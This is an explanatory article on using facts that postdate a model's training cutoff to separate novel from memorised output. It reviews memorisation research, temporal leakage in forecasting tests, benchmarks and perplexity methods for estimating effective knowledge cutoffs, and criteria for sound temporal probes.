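# Using post-cutoff information to tell novel from memorised text in language model outputs

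## The basic argument and what it assumes

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and much of its output repeats or rearranges that writing, but some does not. Researchers need to tell the difference when they evaluate a model. A high exam score is little evidence of ability if the training text included the answers, and correctly "forecasting" a past election is no evidence of forecasting skill when the result was in that text. Most developers keep their training text private, so researchers usually can't search it to check.

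Dates offer another way to tell novel text from memorised text. Every developer stops collecting text at some point, and no model can memorise a fact that did not yet exist when the collecting stopped. If the model states such a fact correctly, the fact must have reached the output in some other way. This argument is very nearly conclusive, but it depends on knowing when collection stopped and when the fact came into existence, both of which testers can get wrong. It also depends on a clear idea of how information gets into a model.

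### How information reaches a model

A model sees most of its training text during pre-training. The developer runs a huge collection of documents through the model, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so that it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) a little better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists the typical kinds of training data: publicly available material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models.

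After pre-training comes post-training, in which the developer trains the same parameters further, on instructions and on people's judgements of which answers are better, until the model behaves as an assistant. Because post-training comes later, it can add events that the pre-training collection missed. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMLagBench* that post-training material has dates too. They tested models on five years of news and found that the accuracy of several dropped at more than one date, possibly because the stages of training ended at different times.

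The remaining path is the text the model receives at the time of use, which can shape its answer without any training. This text includes the user's question, the earlier conversation, and the system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places ahead of the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), the company's own apps supply up-to-date information, such as the current date, at the start of every conversation. Many products also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents when a question comes in and adds them to the model's input. None of this changes the parameters, so a model can repeat this morning's headline from a retrieved page and have no trace of it in the next conversation.

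### What counts as memorised

Memorised content is output that reproduces information from the model's training data, whether word for word or only in substance. Completing a poem word for word from its opening is one example. Mentioning a minister's resignation that the training text reported is another, even if the model uses different words or another language.

Much ordinary output falls under this definition. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* notes that a model must memorise short snippets and facts to answer questions about the world. Even the narrower, verbatim kind appears without any prompting tricks. The same paper found that up to 15% of the text popular chat models wrote in reply to harmless requests, such as for a letter or a tutorial, overlapped with existing text. A model can also memorise a passage without seeing it repeated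 exactly. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) found that near-copies with only a few tokens replaced contributed almost as much to memorisation as exact duplicates.

Novel content is output whose information was not in the training data. This is a weaker requirement than originality. For example, a football score that was not in the training data is novel even if the model copied it from a retrieved page.

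### The argument and its premises

The argument has three steps.

1. The model's training data, from every stage of training, ends at a date *T*.
2. A claim in the model's output was first knowable at a date *t*, later than *T*.
3. So the training data did not contain the claim, and the model did not memorise it.

A claim of this kind is a post-cutoff reference, and *t* is its first-knowable date. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, give a formal version of *t*. Let *K*(*t*) be everything publicly known at time *t*, a body of knowledge that only ever grows. The first-knowable date of a claim *c* is then

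τ(*c*) = inf { *t* : *c* ∈ *K*(*t*), or *c* is derivable from *K*(*t*) },

that is, the earliest time at which the claim was public or followed from what was public. The argument applies when τ(*c*) > *T*. The clause about derivability does real work here. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft questions from news reports, and by hand they threw out items such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. The report carried a date in May 2021, but anyone could have given the answer decades before.

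Each of the inputs can be wrong, including *T*. A developer's stated cutoff can differ by many months from the effective cutoff, the date at which the model's demonstrated knowledge ends. This damages the argument only if the real *T* is later than the tester believes, because a claim that looks too new to memorise may then have been in the training data. If the real *T* is earlier, the argument just misses some cases it could have covered. The tester therefore needs the latest date that any training material could carry, rather than the date at which knowledge becomes thin. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the two separately, as a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" (both are June 2026 for that model). Where a developer gives no date, the release date of a model with downloadable weights is a hard upper bound. Pęzik and colleagues consider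 the release date less dependable for models that users can reach only through a company's interface.

Errors in *t* tend to come from overlooking an earlier source. For example, a tester might date a merger by its press release when a newspaper had reported the talks a month before. Testers can also set *t* too early, and some of these errors are easy to catch. In *TEMPO* (2026), a model must attach a source date to each piece of evidence it uses, and a second model checks whether the date is plausible. Full-year financial results cannot predate the end of the financial year, and quarterly earnings appear one or two months after the quarter closes. If a date fails this check, the second model corrects it.

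An output may also match a fact by chance, because a model can guess and some facts are easier to guess than others. Pęzik and colleagues acknowledge this problem with one of their own questions, about what the singer John Legend performed with two Ukrainian artists at the 2022 Grammy Awards, but they kept it because they judged the exact answer unpredictable enough. Zhang and colleagues offer a rough idea of how often stray later dates appear. They gave three models without search tools 827 forecasting questions whose outcomes came after every model's cutoff. They then measured what share of the reasoning behind each forecast rested on claims from after the forecast date, weighting each claim by its influence on the forecast. The share was between 0.2% and 0.6%, which they attribute to invention, such as a made-up policy announcement with a future date. Most such inventions will be false,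 but a model that produces enough of them can occasionally be right, so a specific name or figure is better evidence than a vague trend.

Even if both dates hold and the match is no accident, it follows only that the model did not memorise the claim. This does not show that the model reasoned its way to the claim, and retrieval is a much more ordinary explanation. The formal definition also limits what reasoning could explain. If the claim followed strictly from what was public before *T*, it was first knowable before *T* and so was never a post-cutoff reference. Reasoning can therefore contribute only a forecast that happens to come true.

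Text with no post-cutoff references may also be entirely novel. Zhang and colleagues assign timeless truths a first-knowable date of minus infinity, so a date test would find nothing in a proof, even one that no one had ever written down. A post-cutoff reference shows only that the claim containing it is novel, and the rest of the paragraph may be memorised boilerplate.

### Two readings of a post-cutoff claim

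For an ordinary model in ordinary use, a correct post-cutoff claim is evidence against memorisation, but it does not show that the model inferred the claim. Claude Opus 5 is a real example. Its system card gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on July 1. A user who asks Opus 5 about the suspension in Anthropic's app should still get an accurate account, because *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's system prompt for that app, describes the events. The prompt also states that they fall after the training-data cutoff and that Claude knows of them "only from this notice". The model neither memorised the answer nor inferred it, but someone who had never seen the prompt could easily credit it with a remarkable deduction or decide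 that the stated cutoff was false.

A correct later fact is a fault when a model or a test should stop at some earlier date. Researchers often test how well a model forecasts by asking about events that are already over and telling it to answer as of a date before the outcome. A correct later fact in the answer is then evidence of temporal leakage, which means that information from after the chosen date has reached the answer. *ExAnte* (2025), a benchmark for this problem, includes a task in which models write facts about a topic under a date limit. With a limit of 2021, a mention of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would count as leakage. Leakage rates on the task typically ran from 10% to 20%. Leakage can also affect a vintage model, one that its makers meant to train only on text from before a chosen historical date. If such a model describes a later event correctly, later text probably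 slipped into its training data.

Work on leakage often uses "cutoff" for the date the tester chose rather than the end of the training data, *T*. To avoid confusion, this section calls the tester's date *R*. In forecasting tests on past events, *R* usually lies well before *T*. A claim that first became knowable between *R* and *T* is then leakage, and the model may well have memorised it. A claim that first became knowable after *T* is also leakage, but it cannot have come from the training data. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) similarly distinguishes knowledge of outcomes in a model's weights from later evidence found through retrieval.

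The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much *T* matters. Besides the 827 questions that no model could have memorised, they used 1,942 whose outcomes came before every model's cutoff and so could have been memorised. For both sets, they instructed the models in the prompt to keep to the date limit, again with no search tool. For each of the three models, the leaked share of the reasoning was at least five times higher on the older questions (5.2%, 2.7% and 1.0%) than on the newer ones (0.6%, 0.5% and 0.2%).

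The two readings also call for opposite assumptions about vague dates. When a claim is dated only "2023", for example, Zhang and colleagues treat it as December 31, 2023, so as not to overlook a leak. A tester who wants to rule out memorisation should assume January 1, because a date that is too late would make old information look new.

### Comparing outputs with the training corpus

The main practical advantage of a date test is that it needs no access to the training data. Researchers who have the data can compare an output with it directly, even if the output contains no datable claims, but they have to decide what counts as a match.

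Researchers usually check whether a text was in the training data by looking for shared *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. Under one common and deliberately broad definition, a text is a member of the training set if it shares at least one *n*-gram with any document there. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this definition by deleting text from the training data. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete up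 to 40% of them word for word.

These completions came from near-duplicates in the training data rather than from creativity. Liu and colleagues searched the original data for text close to a random selection of the completed passages and found near-duplicates every time, each different enough to escape the filter. A much stricter filter, which removed any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a target, reduced the share of targets still completed to about 1%, and more of those that remained were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the design on another model, OLMo-2-1B, and many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which circulates in many slightly different copies. So a passage can be absent from the training data by the *n*-gram definition and still be memorised in substance.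 Date tests avoid this problem, because data that ended in May cannot contain a near-duplicate, a paraphrase or a translation of a report about something that happened in June.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Attributability*, try to repair the corpus comparison by matching information instead of wording. They count an output as novel if the pre-training corpus holds no passage of similar meaning. The procedure starts by cutting the corpus into chunks of up to 512 tokens and converting each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For any given output, the software retrieves the 100 nearest chunks. A slower and more exact program, ColBERTv2, then reranks these by comparing them with the output in finer detail. The best match yields a similarity score, but a raw score is hard to interpret, so Davydov and colleagues put human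 writing that they know to be absent from the corpus through the same steps. The final figure is

*N* = medianᵢ [ *s*(*q*ᵢ) / μ ],

where *s*(*q*ᵢ) is the similarity per token between the *i*-th piece of the output and its best match, and μ is the average of the same quantity for the human text. A value below 1 means that the output lies further from the corpus than new human writing does.

Davydov and colleagues applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training corpora. When continuing a human document from its first 1,000 tokens, SmolLM was about as novel as the human author and SmolLM2 slightly less so. Without a human document to start from, both stayed closer to their training data. Instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM2 scored as more novel than the untuned versions on all three benchmarks, and the researchers conclude that the tuning encourages more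 distinct answers. But instruction tuning is a form of post-training, and the index covers only the pre-training corpus. Anything a model picked up in post-training would therefore look novel, which could account for some of the gain.

Low similarity also doesn't guarantee quality. Random text would score as highly novel, so the benchmark comparisons leave out wrong or very poor answers. Even this filter lets odd cases through. For a question about what happens if you swallow gum, the tuned model generated a warning about a blockage in the digestive system, while the reference answer was that the gum passes through. The warning was accepted as correct and scored as more novel than the reference.

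The corpus chunks and index for these small models take up about 20 terabytes. Liu (2025) dismisses embedding similarity as too resource-intensive for corpora of trillions of tokens in slides on the deletion work, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* Davydov and colleagues have shown that it is feasible when the corpus is public, though it takes substantial resources. An outsider cannot run the comparison for a model whose developer keeps the data private.

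Liu and colleagues also ran their experiment in the other direction, which required passages that a model had certainly never seen, so they chose passages by date. One was an excerpt from a New York Times article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, published too recently to be in the training data of Google's Gemma-2 models. They made 2,000 garbled versions of each passage, for instance by swapping tokens for random ones or flipping letters between upper and lower case, so that no version shared an *n*-gram with the original. After brief further training on the garbled text, many of the models could reproduce the original passage almost perfectly. A search of the added data for matching *n*-grams would have found nothing. A tester who took *T* from the end of pre-training would also have wrongly concluded that the passage was too new to be memorised.

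## Finding when a model's knowledge ends

A date test can only be as accurate as the tester's estimate of *T*, the end of the model's training data. Testers have four main ways to estimate *T*. The easiest is to read the developer's documentation, which requires no access to the model. The second is to ask the model, which requires only a chat window. The third is to test the model on dated questions, which requires the same access but takes hundreds or thousands of queries and some way of grading the answers. The most demanding is to compute surprise scores, which measure how improbable a dated text is according to the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Outsiders can usually get these probabilities only for models with downloadable weights.

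The resulting dates can differ by months and sometimes by years, partly because stated and effective cutoffs aren't estimates of the same thing.

### What the developer states

Stated cutoffs for recent models usually fall a few months before release. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four models in its latest line-up: Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026 for a model that came out on September 3. Many developers publish no cutoff date. In September, Jozefiak (2026) could find a published date for only 10 of the 20 current models in *How stale is your AI?*, a personal tracker.

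Cutoff dates also mean different things. Anthropic defines its "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date is February 2025, but Anthropic states in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that it trained the model on data up to July 2025. A tester who relied on the February date would treat five months of training text as unseen. Google gives two dates for Gemini 3.8 Flash, March 2026 in general and January 2025 for some domains, according to Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) in *FinCutBench*.

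Even a cutoff date for all the training data may be too early. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page lists May 2026 as both the reliable cutoff and the training-data cutoff. Yet Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model, a disclosure for the EU market, states that the company acquired or collected some of the data as late as July 2026, the month of release. Text collected in July may have been written much earlier, so this doesn't show that the training data contained any summer news, but an outsider can't rule it out. For example, the suspension of Claude Fable 5 on June 12 falls within the collection period, so a tester who calls it a post-cutoff event is relying on Anthropic's statement in the system prompt.

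*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers don't publish cutoff dates to help anyone separate training data from test data, and estimates that a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past the stated cutoff. The wording can also be loose. *Re-Search* (2026) lists May 2025 as the cutoff for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, based on a summary in which DeepSeek says only that it collected some of the data by about then, without dating the rest.

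Second-hand lists add copying errors, so the original is worth checking. Pęzik and colleagues give July 2024 as the declared cutoff of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, but OpenAI's model card gives June 2024.

### What the model answers about itself

Asking a model for its cutoff is quick, but the answer is often wrong and usually too early. Pęzik and colleagues compared the answers from 35 models with the developers' dates. xAI's Grok-4 gave November 2023 (October in the paper's summary table), while xAI's date is November 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024 against a declared January 2025. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, almost three years too early.

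A model asked for its cutoff has no log of its own training to check. It generates a date as it does any other text, from patterns in its training data, and much of the writing about cutoffs in that data concerns earlier models. Post-training may also make the answer more cautious, which is one explanation Pęzik and colleagues offer for GPT-OSS-120B.

A correct answer may not tell the tester much either. Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.3 models all reported December 2023, exactly Meta's stated date. But *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that Llama's chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message, contains a hard-coded line giving December 2023 as the cutoff. A model can simply copy the date from there. The templates for Mistral, gpt-oss, Granite and SmolLM3 have a similar line. (GPT-OSS-120B must therefore have answered 2021 in spite of such a line, or in a set-up that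 left it out.)

Some testers instead ask the model for today's date, expecting an answer near the end of its training data. Shankar (2026) tried this with a range of models in a personal blog post, *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, and found that the answers tracked his quiz-based estimates fairly well. He had to leave out recent OpenAI models because OpenAI's API inserts the real date into every request.

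Models are also unreliable at reporting which individual facts they know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 2,226 facts, comparing how often each model answered correctly with how often it claimed to know the answer. Some models claimed to know fewer answers than they got right, and others claimed to know more.

Consistent answers about a cutoff don't prove that a model's knowledge ends there. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that the August 2024 version of GPT-4o gives October 2023 as its cutoff, in agreement with OpenAI's documentation, and denies knowing of any event from November 2023 onward. Post-training could produce the same denials, because a model taught to decline questions about events after a certain date will decline them whether or not its parameters hold the answer.

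### How LLMLagBench finds a cutoff

A tester can estimate when a model's knowledge ends by asking it about dated facts rather than asking it for its cutoff date. The tester collects facts from a long run of months, asks about all of them, and looks for the date at which the answers get worse. Each question must be impossible to answer before its date, or the drop in accuracy will be less sharp.

LLMLagBench, a benchmark by Pęzik and colleagues, does this with general news. They grouped about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 by story within each day. The language model DeepSeek-V3 drafted roughly 8,400 questions, and the researchers selected 1,713 of them by hand, about seven for each week. Typical questions are when the actor Adan Canto died and who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024.

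Every tested model receives the same 1,713 questions, with instructions to answer concisely, avoid speculation, and write "I don't know" if necessary. DeepSeek-V3 compares each answer with a reference answer and grades it 0 for no overlap, 1 for partial overlap or 2 for full agreement. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.81 and 0.83). In a separate pass, DeepSeek-V3 marks which answers were refusals or evasions.

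The grades, in date order, form a noisy series of zeros, ones and twos. To find where the average shifts, Pęzik and colleagues use a changepoint algorithm called PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time. PELT cuts the series into segments and looks for the cuts that minimise

total cost = Σ *C*(segment) + β*m*,

where *C* measures how badly a single average fits the scores in a segment, *m* is the number of cuts, and β is a fixed penalty for each cut. To detect shifts in an average, *C* is usually the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the segment's mean. Without the penalty, the cheapest solution would be to give every score its own segment, which fits perfectly and is of no use to anyone.

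A made-up series of ten scores illustrates the trade-off between fit and number of cuts: 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The overall mean is 1, and the squared differences from it add up to 8. A cut after the fifth score gives segments with means of 1.8 and 0.2, and the squared differences from those means add up to 1.6. With a penalty of 2 per cut, the total is 3.6, which is less than 8, so the algorithm makes the cut. A second cut could reduce the squared differences by at most 1.6 but would add another 2 in penalty, so the algorithm stops at one. A lower penalty can yield more changepoints from the same data, and a higher one fewer.

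PELT finds the same answer as trying every possible set of cuts, but takes less time because it discards dates that can no longer be part of the best solution. Pęzik and colleagues chose it because the tester does not have to specify the number of changepoints in advance, and they suspected that many models have more than one.

### What the benchmark found

Grok-4 gave the clearest result. Its average score stayed near 1.7 from the beginning of 2021 until late 2024, then fell at two changepoints, on November 18, 2024 and January 1, 2025. Refusals rose from 6.5% to 77% over the same period. Pęzik and colleagues put the earliest probable cutoff in late 2024, which agrees with xAI's stated date and is about a year later than the model's self-reported cutoff.

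Claude Sonnet 4's average fell in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Refusals rose from 28.7% to 46.8% and then to 95.1%. The second drop fits Anthropic's declared cutoff date of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first may mark the end of an initial round of pre-training, with a more selective set of newer text added later.

That explanation has a problem, because at least 11 of the tested models, from nine developers, have their first changepoint on February 19 or 26, 2023. The nine developers include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Moonshot AI, and they are unlikely to have all ended a training stage in the same fortnight. A common cause seems more plausible, such as harder questions from that point on, or a change in the amount of news in web data that many developers share. Partial cutoffs may well be real, since developers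 do train in stages, but a step in the scores isn't enough to identify one.

For GPT-OSS-120B, PELT found a single changepoint in September 2023, nine months before the June 2024 cutoff in OpenAI's model card. The model did poorly even on older news, averaging 0.72 before the drop and 0.19 after it. A low starting score makes the end of the training data harder to detect, because a model that recalls little news from any month may not noticeably recall the last months of its training text. Two of Google's Gemma 3 models also dropped before their declared cutoff of August 2024. The last drop came in May 2024 for the version with 27 billion parameters and in January 2024 for the version with 4 billion. One small model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, scored so low throughout that PELT found no changepoint.

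Refusals complicate all of these results because they score zero, the same as not knowing the answer. A model trained on later text but taught to refuse will therefore seem to have an earlier cutoff. GPT-4o refused 99% of the questions after its October 2023 changepoint, so its drop could mark the start of a refusal policy, the end of its knowledge, or both. Only 32.2% of GPT-OSS-120B's later answers were refusals, so its low score comes mostly from wrong answers.

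Pęzik and colleagues also compared two closely related models. Mistral-small-3.2-24b-instruct declined almost every question about 2025 and got all 15 that it tried wrong. PLLuM, a version that other developers had trained further, answered far more often. It earned full marks on 20 of 252 questions (7.9%) from after its own cutoff. Some of these were guesses, since a question about a tennis semi-final between two named players gives a guess an even chance of being right. Others were probably grading errors. For example, a model asked for the date of George Foreman's death in March 2025 might reply that he is still alive, and the grader could accept this as reasonable. A few correct answers beyond the drop are therefore expected and are weak evidence of later training data.

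### How far other quizzes agree

Forced-choice questions avoid most refusals. Li and colleagues built FinCutBench from 9,000 questions about finance and the economy, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, half in Chinese and half in English. The model chooses one of four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Each model answers every question three times without any documents.

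They fit a curve with three parts instead of using PELT: a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. Their "FinCut Boundary" is the first month on the low plateau. It differs from the last month that the model knows well, which comes earlier if the decline is gradual. They also repeat the procedure on 1,000 resampled sets of questions and report the range that contains the middle 90% of the resulting dates.

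| Model | Released | Developer's date | First month on the low plateau | Range under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | March–June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March–July 2026 |
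| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 (reliable) | February 2025 | July 2024–April 2025 |

The two OpenAI models are the main concern because their fitted curves stay above their low levels after the stated cutoffs. The curve for GPT-6 Astra is still elevated in May 2026, and the curve for GPT-5.6 Sol stays elevated for about three months past its stated date. Later text may have got into training, or the questions may explain the result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some facts may have circulated before the month they assigned to them, and that a model can sometimes infer the right option. Either way, it is not safe to assume that Sol has memorised no text from after February 16.

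One check tests whether harder questions, a possible cause of the February 2023 drops in LLMLagBench, could explain a decline in accuracy. Four older Qwen2.5 models, used as controls, answered the same questions and scored close to 25% on average. Accuracy fell more for each of the five newer models than for the controls, so harder questions can't explain the whole decline.

The results also differ by subject, even within finance. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the low plateau began in March 2026 for the movements of whole markets, in June for industries and supply chains, and in August for economic data and policy. A single cutoff for this model would hide that five-month spread. Li and colleagues detected no decline for price moves of individual assets.

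Other quizzes usually put the end of a model's knowledge earlier than its developer does. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave each model only a date and asked it 20 times for the market outcome that followed. The effective cutoff was the last month in which the model's rate of recall stayed above 10%. The test gave a usable cutoff for twelve models. Seven of these had an official cutoff, and the effective cutoff was three to eight months earlier for five of them, the same for one, and a month later for one. Three small models gave outcomes for every period but were right no more often than chance, so Jia reports no cutoff for them.

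These dates also depend on the method. Moving Jia's 10% threshold to anywhere between 5% and 20% shifted the cutoff by a month at most for nine of the twelve models, but by as much as nine months for Kimi-K2.6. Changing the randomness of the sampling moved another model's cutoff by four months. Jia also warns that several recent services turn on search tools by default. Leaving them on would make the test measure what the search engine can find instead of what the model knows.

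Jia's test puts Claude Haiku 4.5's cutoff at October 2024. Li and colleagues place its low plateau at February 2025, with a range of nine months around that. Anthropic calls the model's knowledge reliable up to February 2025 and trained it on data up to July 2025. These dates can all be right because the model's knowledge declines gradually, and each date marks a different point in that decline.

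### The case of Claude Opus 5

In August 2026, Shankar quizzed models on daily events from Wikipedia pages, such as the one on 2025 in the United States, asking them to pick what had happened on a given day from eight options. He then plotted the error rate against the date of the events. The curves rose gradually, which he attributes to models guessing some events just beyond their training data and to that data's thin coverage of the most recent events. He therefore uses the midpoint of the rise to estimate when a model's knowledge ends.

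For GPT-5.4, the midpoint matched OpenAI's published date. For the GPT-5.6 family, it fell around late February 2026, close to the stated cutoff and well before the June date that Li and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap arises because the dates are defined differently, since the midpoint of a slope comes before its end.

Opus 5 has a published cutoff of May 2026, yet its answers on this quiz seemed to show no more knowledge than those of earlier Anthropic models with January 2026 cutoffs. Shankar tried other kinds of questions to see whether the quiz was at fault, and he found the same limit when he asked about software package versions. He speculates that all Anthropic models from Opus 4.7 onward share one pre-training run, with data ending around late December 2025.

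This is one person's estimate, and he says parts of it could be entirely wrong, but it is compatible with what Anthropic has published. Anthropic's summary mentions chats, coding sessions and synthetic text among the sources. If the company built Opus 5 on an older base and added newer material in later stages, that material could be too sparse or too specialised to help with questions about daily news. In that case, a tester who trusted the quiz and set *T* at December 2025 would count anything from the first half of 2026 as novel, even though some of it may have been in the training data.

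### Surprise scores and the pull of old copies

Researchers can see how this happens when the training data are public. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the distinction between reported and effective cutoffs, and they measured the latter with perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token, given the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the training data tends to have a lower perplexity.

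Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values and averaged the rest. Because raw perplexities are not comparable between unrelated models, they rescaled the monthly averages *P* to run from 0 to 1:

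relative perplexity = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min).

After min-max scaling, the month with the value 0 is the effective cutoff, the date of the version that the model matches best. Since the topics stay the same from month to month, the comparison is mostly between older and newer wordings of the same pages. A few hundred pages were enough to reproduce the results, but the curves became erratic with only 50.

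Three families of models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, had a sharp minimum at March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the dataset's makers deliberately included three times. The RedPajama models had their minimum in mid-2019, although their training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues indexed almost 4 trillion tokens of training text from several datasets, searched for passages resembling the Wikipedia pages, and matched each one to the closest monthly version. In the RedPajama data, over 80% of the matching documents were pre-2023 versions. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive that takes repeated snapshots of the web. A 2023 snapshot adds a lot of old text because it contains many pages that other sites copied from Wikipedia years earlier and never updated.

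Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, should have thinned these copies out but often failed. Two versions of an article that differ only in spacing or citation numbering can both get past a filter. The researchers also found exact duplicates in data that was supposed to have none. Falcon RefinedWeb excluded Wikipedia's own site, but because of copies on other sites, the model trained on it still had a minimum around January 2020. In the RedPajama data, old versions could appear many times, while the 2023 copy usually contributed each page once.

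The Pile offers a check, because researchers had trained one set of Pythia models on the original dataset and another on a deduplicated version without the extra Wikipedia copies. The second set did not show the sharp minimum. Its effective cutoff was also earlier, because deduplication had changed the balance between old and new copies.

Results differ for news articles, since most don't change after publication. Cheng and colleagues measured models' perplexity on New York Times articles grouped by month, and it rose in early 2020 for models whose web data ended then. The same method can thus find where one kind of material ends but miss the end of another.

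The method in *Dated Data* can now rarely be used on the largest commercial models, because it needs token probabilities that their developers generally don't provide. Researchers still use it on open models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) ran the published code on five models that the original paper had not covered. Other researchers check models trained only on older text by applying surprise scores to descriptions of historical events.

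### Choosing a safe date

An early effective cutoff does not prove that a model saw no later text. RedPajama has an effective cutoff in 2019, but its data includes a whole encyclopedia from 2023. A quiz can also miss later text because a refusal policy masks it, a small model retains too little of it, or the developer added it in a form that the quiz doesn't cover. Quiz scores are also averages, so a model may still know individual facts from months on the low plateau, as Li and colleagues note. A single memorised fact is enough to spoil a test for novelty.

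Correct answers are therefore stronger evidence about a model's cutoff than poor ones. If a model reliably answers questions about March whose answers could not have been predicted, with retrieval off and no hints in its input, some of its training data almost certainly came from March or later. If it answers questions about April poorly, its training data may still have included text from April.

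In practice, it is best to treat the cutoff as a range for each kind of material and to use the end of the range that makes the test less likely to mislead. Someone who wants to rule out memorisation should start from the latest of three dates: the stated training-data cutoff, any later collection date the developer has disclosed, and the upper end of the measured ranges. They should then choose facts from at least a few months after that date. This margin covers the overshoot described in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* and facts that became public a little earlier than the tester thought. Someone who needs facts that the model has probably learned should choose them from before the earliest estimate.

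For Claude Opus 5, facts from February 2026 would look new by Shankar's estimate, and facts from June would look new by Anthropic's stated cutoff. Neither choice is safe, because Anthropic was collecting data until July. It is more sensible to use facts from the model's release on July 24 onward, and facts from the autumn are better still. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured range is also a reason to start from its release on July 9 instead of the February cutoff.

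A hosted model's release date is a safe bound only if the company keeps the weights behind that version name unchanged. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that the vast majority of providers keep them unchanged but can still update the system prompt. Testers should therefore record the exact version and the date of each query, and use the API with search turned off where possible.

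## Choosing facts that could not have been known earlier

Once testers have a safe date for *T*, they need facts that nobody could have known until after that date. A question about such a fact is called a temporal probe.

A sound probe meets four conditions:

- The tester has checked the first-knowable date against earlier sources.
- Nobody could have predicted the answer.
- Enough people wrote about the fact that a model trained later would probably know it.
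- The question has one clear answer.

A model can answer correctly without any post-cutoff information if a fact is misdated or the answer is predictable. If few sources covered the fact or the answer is unclear, a model may seem not to know something that was in its training data.

News archives are a common source of dates, but the dates publishers put on their pages are unreliable. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how news affects models' forecasts, drew on 17.4 million articles from a web archive covering June 2024 to September 2025. Their publication dates ran from 1995 to 2029, so the researchers dated each article by when the archive's crawler fetched it. A crawl date proves that a text existed by a certain day, which is what a forecasting test needs. A probe needs evidence that nobody had published the fact before a certain day. No single document can provide that,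 so the tester has to look for earlier reports, announcements and leaks.

### Why most news questions fail

Pęzik and colleagues kept only 1,713 of LLMLagBench's 8,415 draft questions, about 20%. They kept between 18% and 27% of the questions from each of the eleven news outlets, so the high rejection rate was probably due to the drafting rather than to any particular outlet. Coverage was less of a concern, since an average of ten outlets had reported each selected story.

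One of the passing sample questions they published asks when Disney announced that Bob Iger would return as chief executive. The news came as a surprise on November 20, 2022, newspapers everywhere reported it, and only one date is correct. Another asks for the final score of a tennis match between Andy Murray and Matteo Berrettini, which is much harder to guess than the winner.

Many rejected questions concerned scheduled events, such as the start of Rosh Hashanah in 2022. Automatic filters can miss such questions. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) describe Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions that language models write from each day's news and then check. One published question was how many US states the total solar eclipse of April 8, 2024 would cross. Astronomers could calculate the path long in advance, so the first-knowable date is far earlier than the news report.

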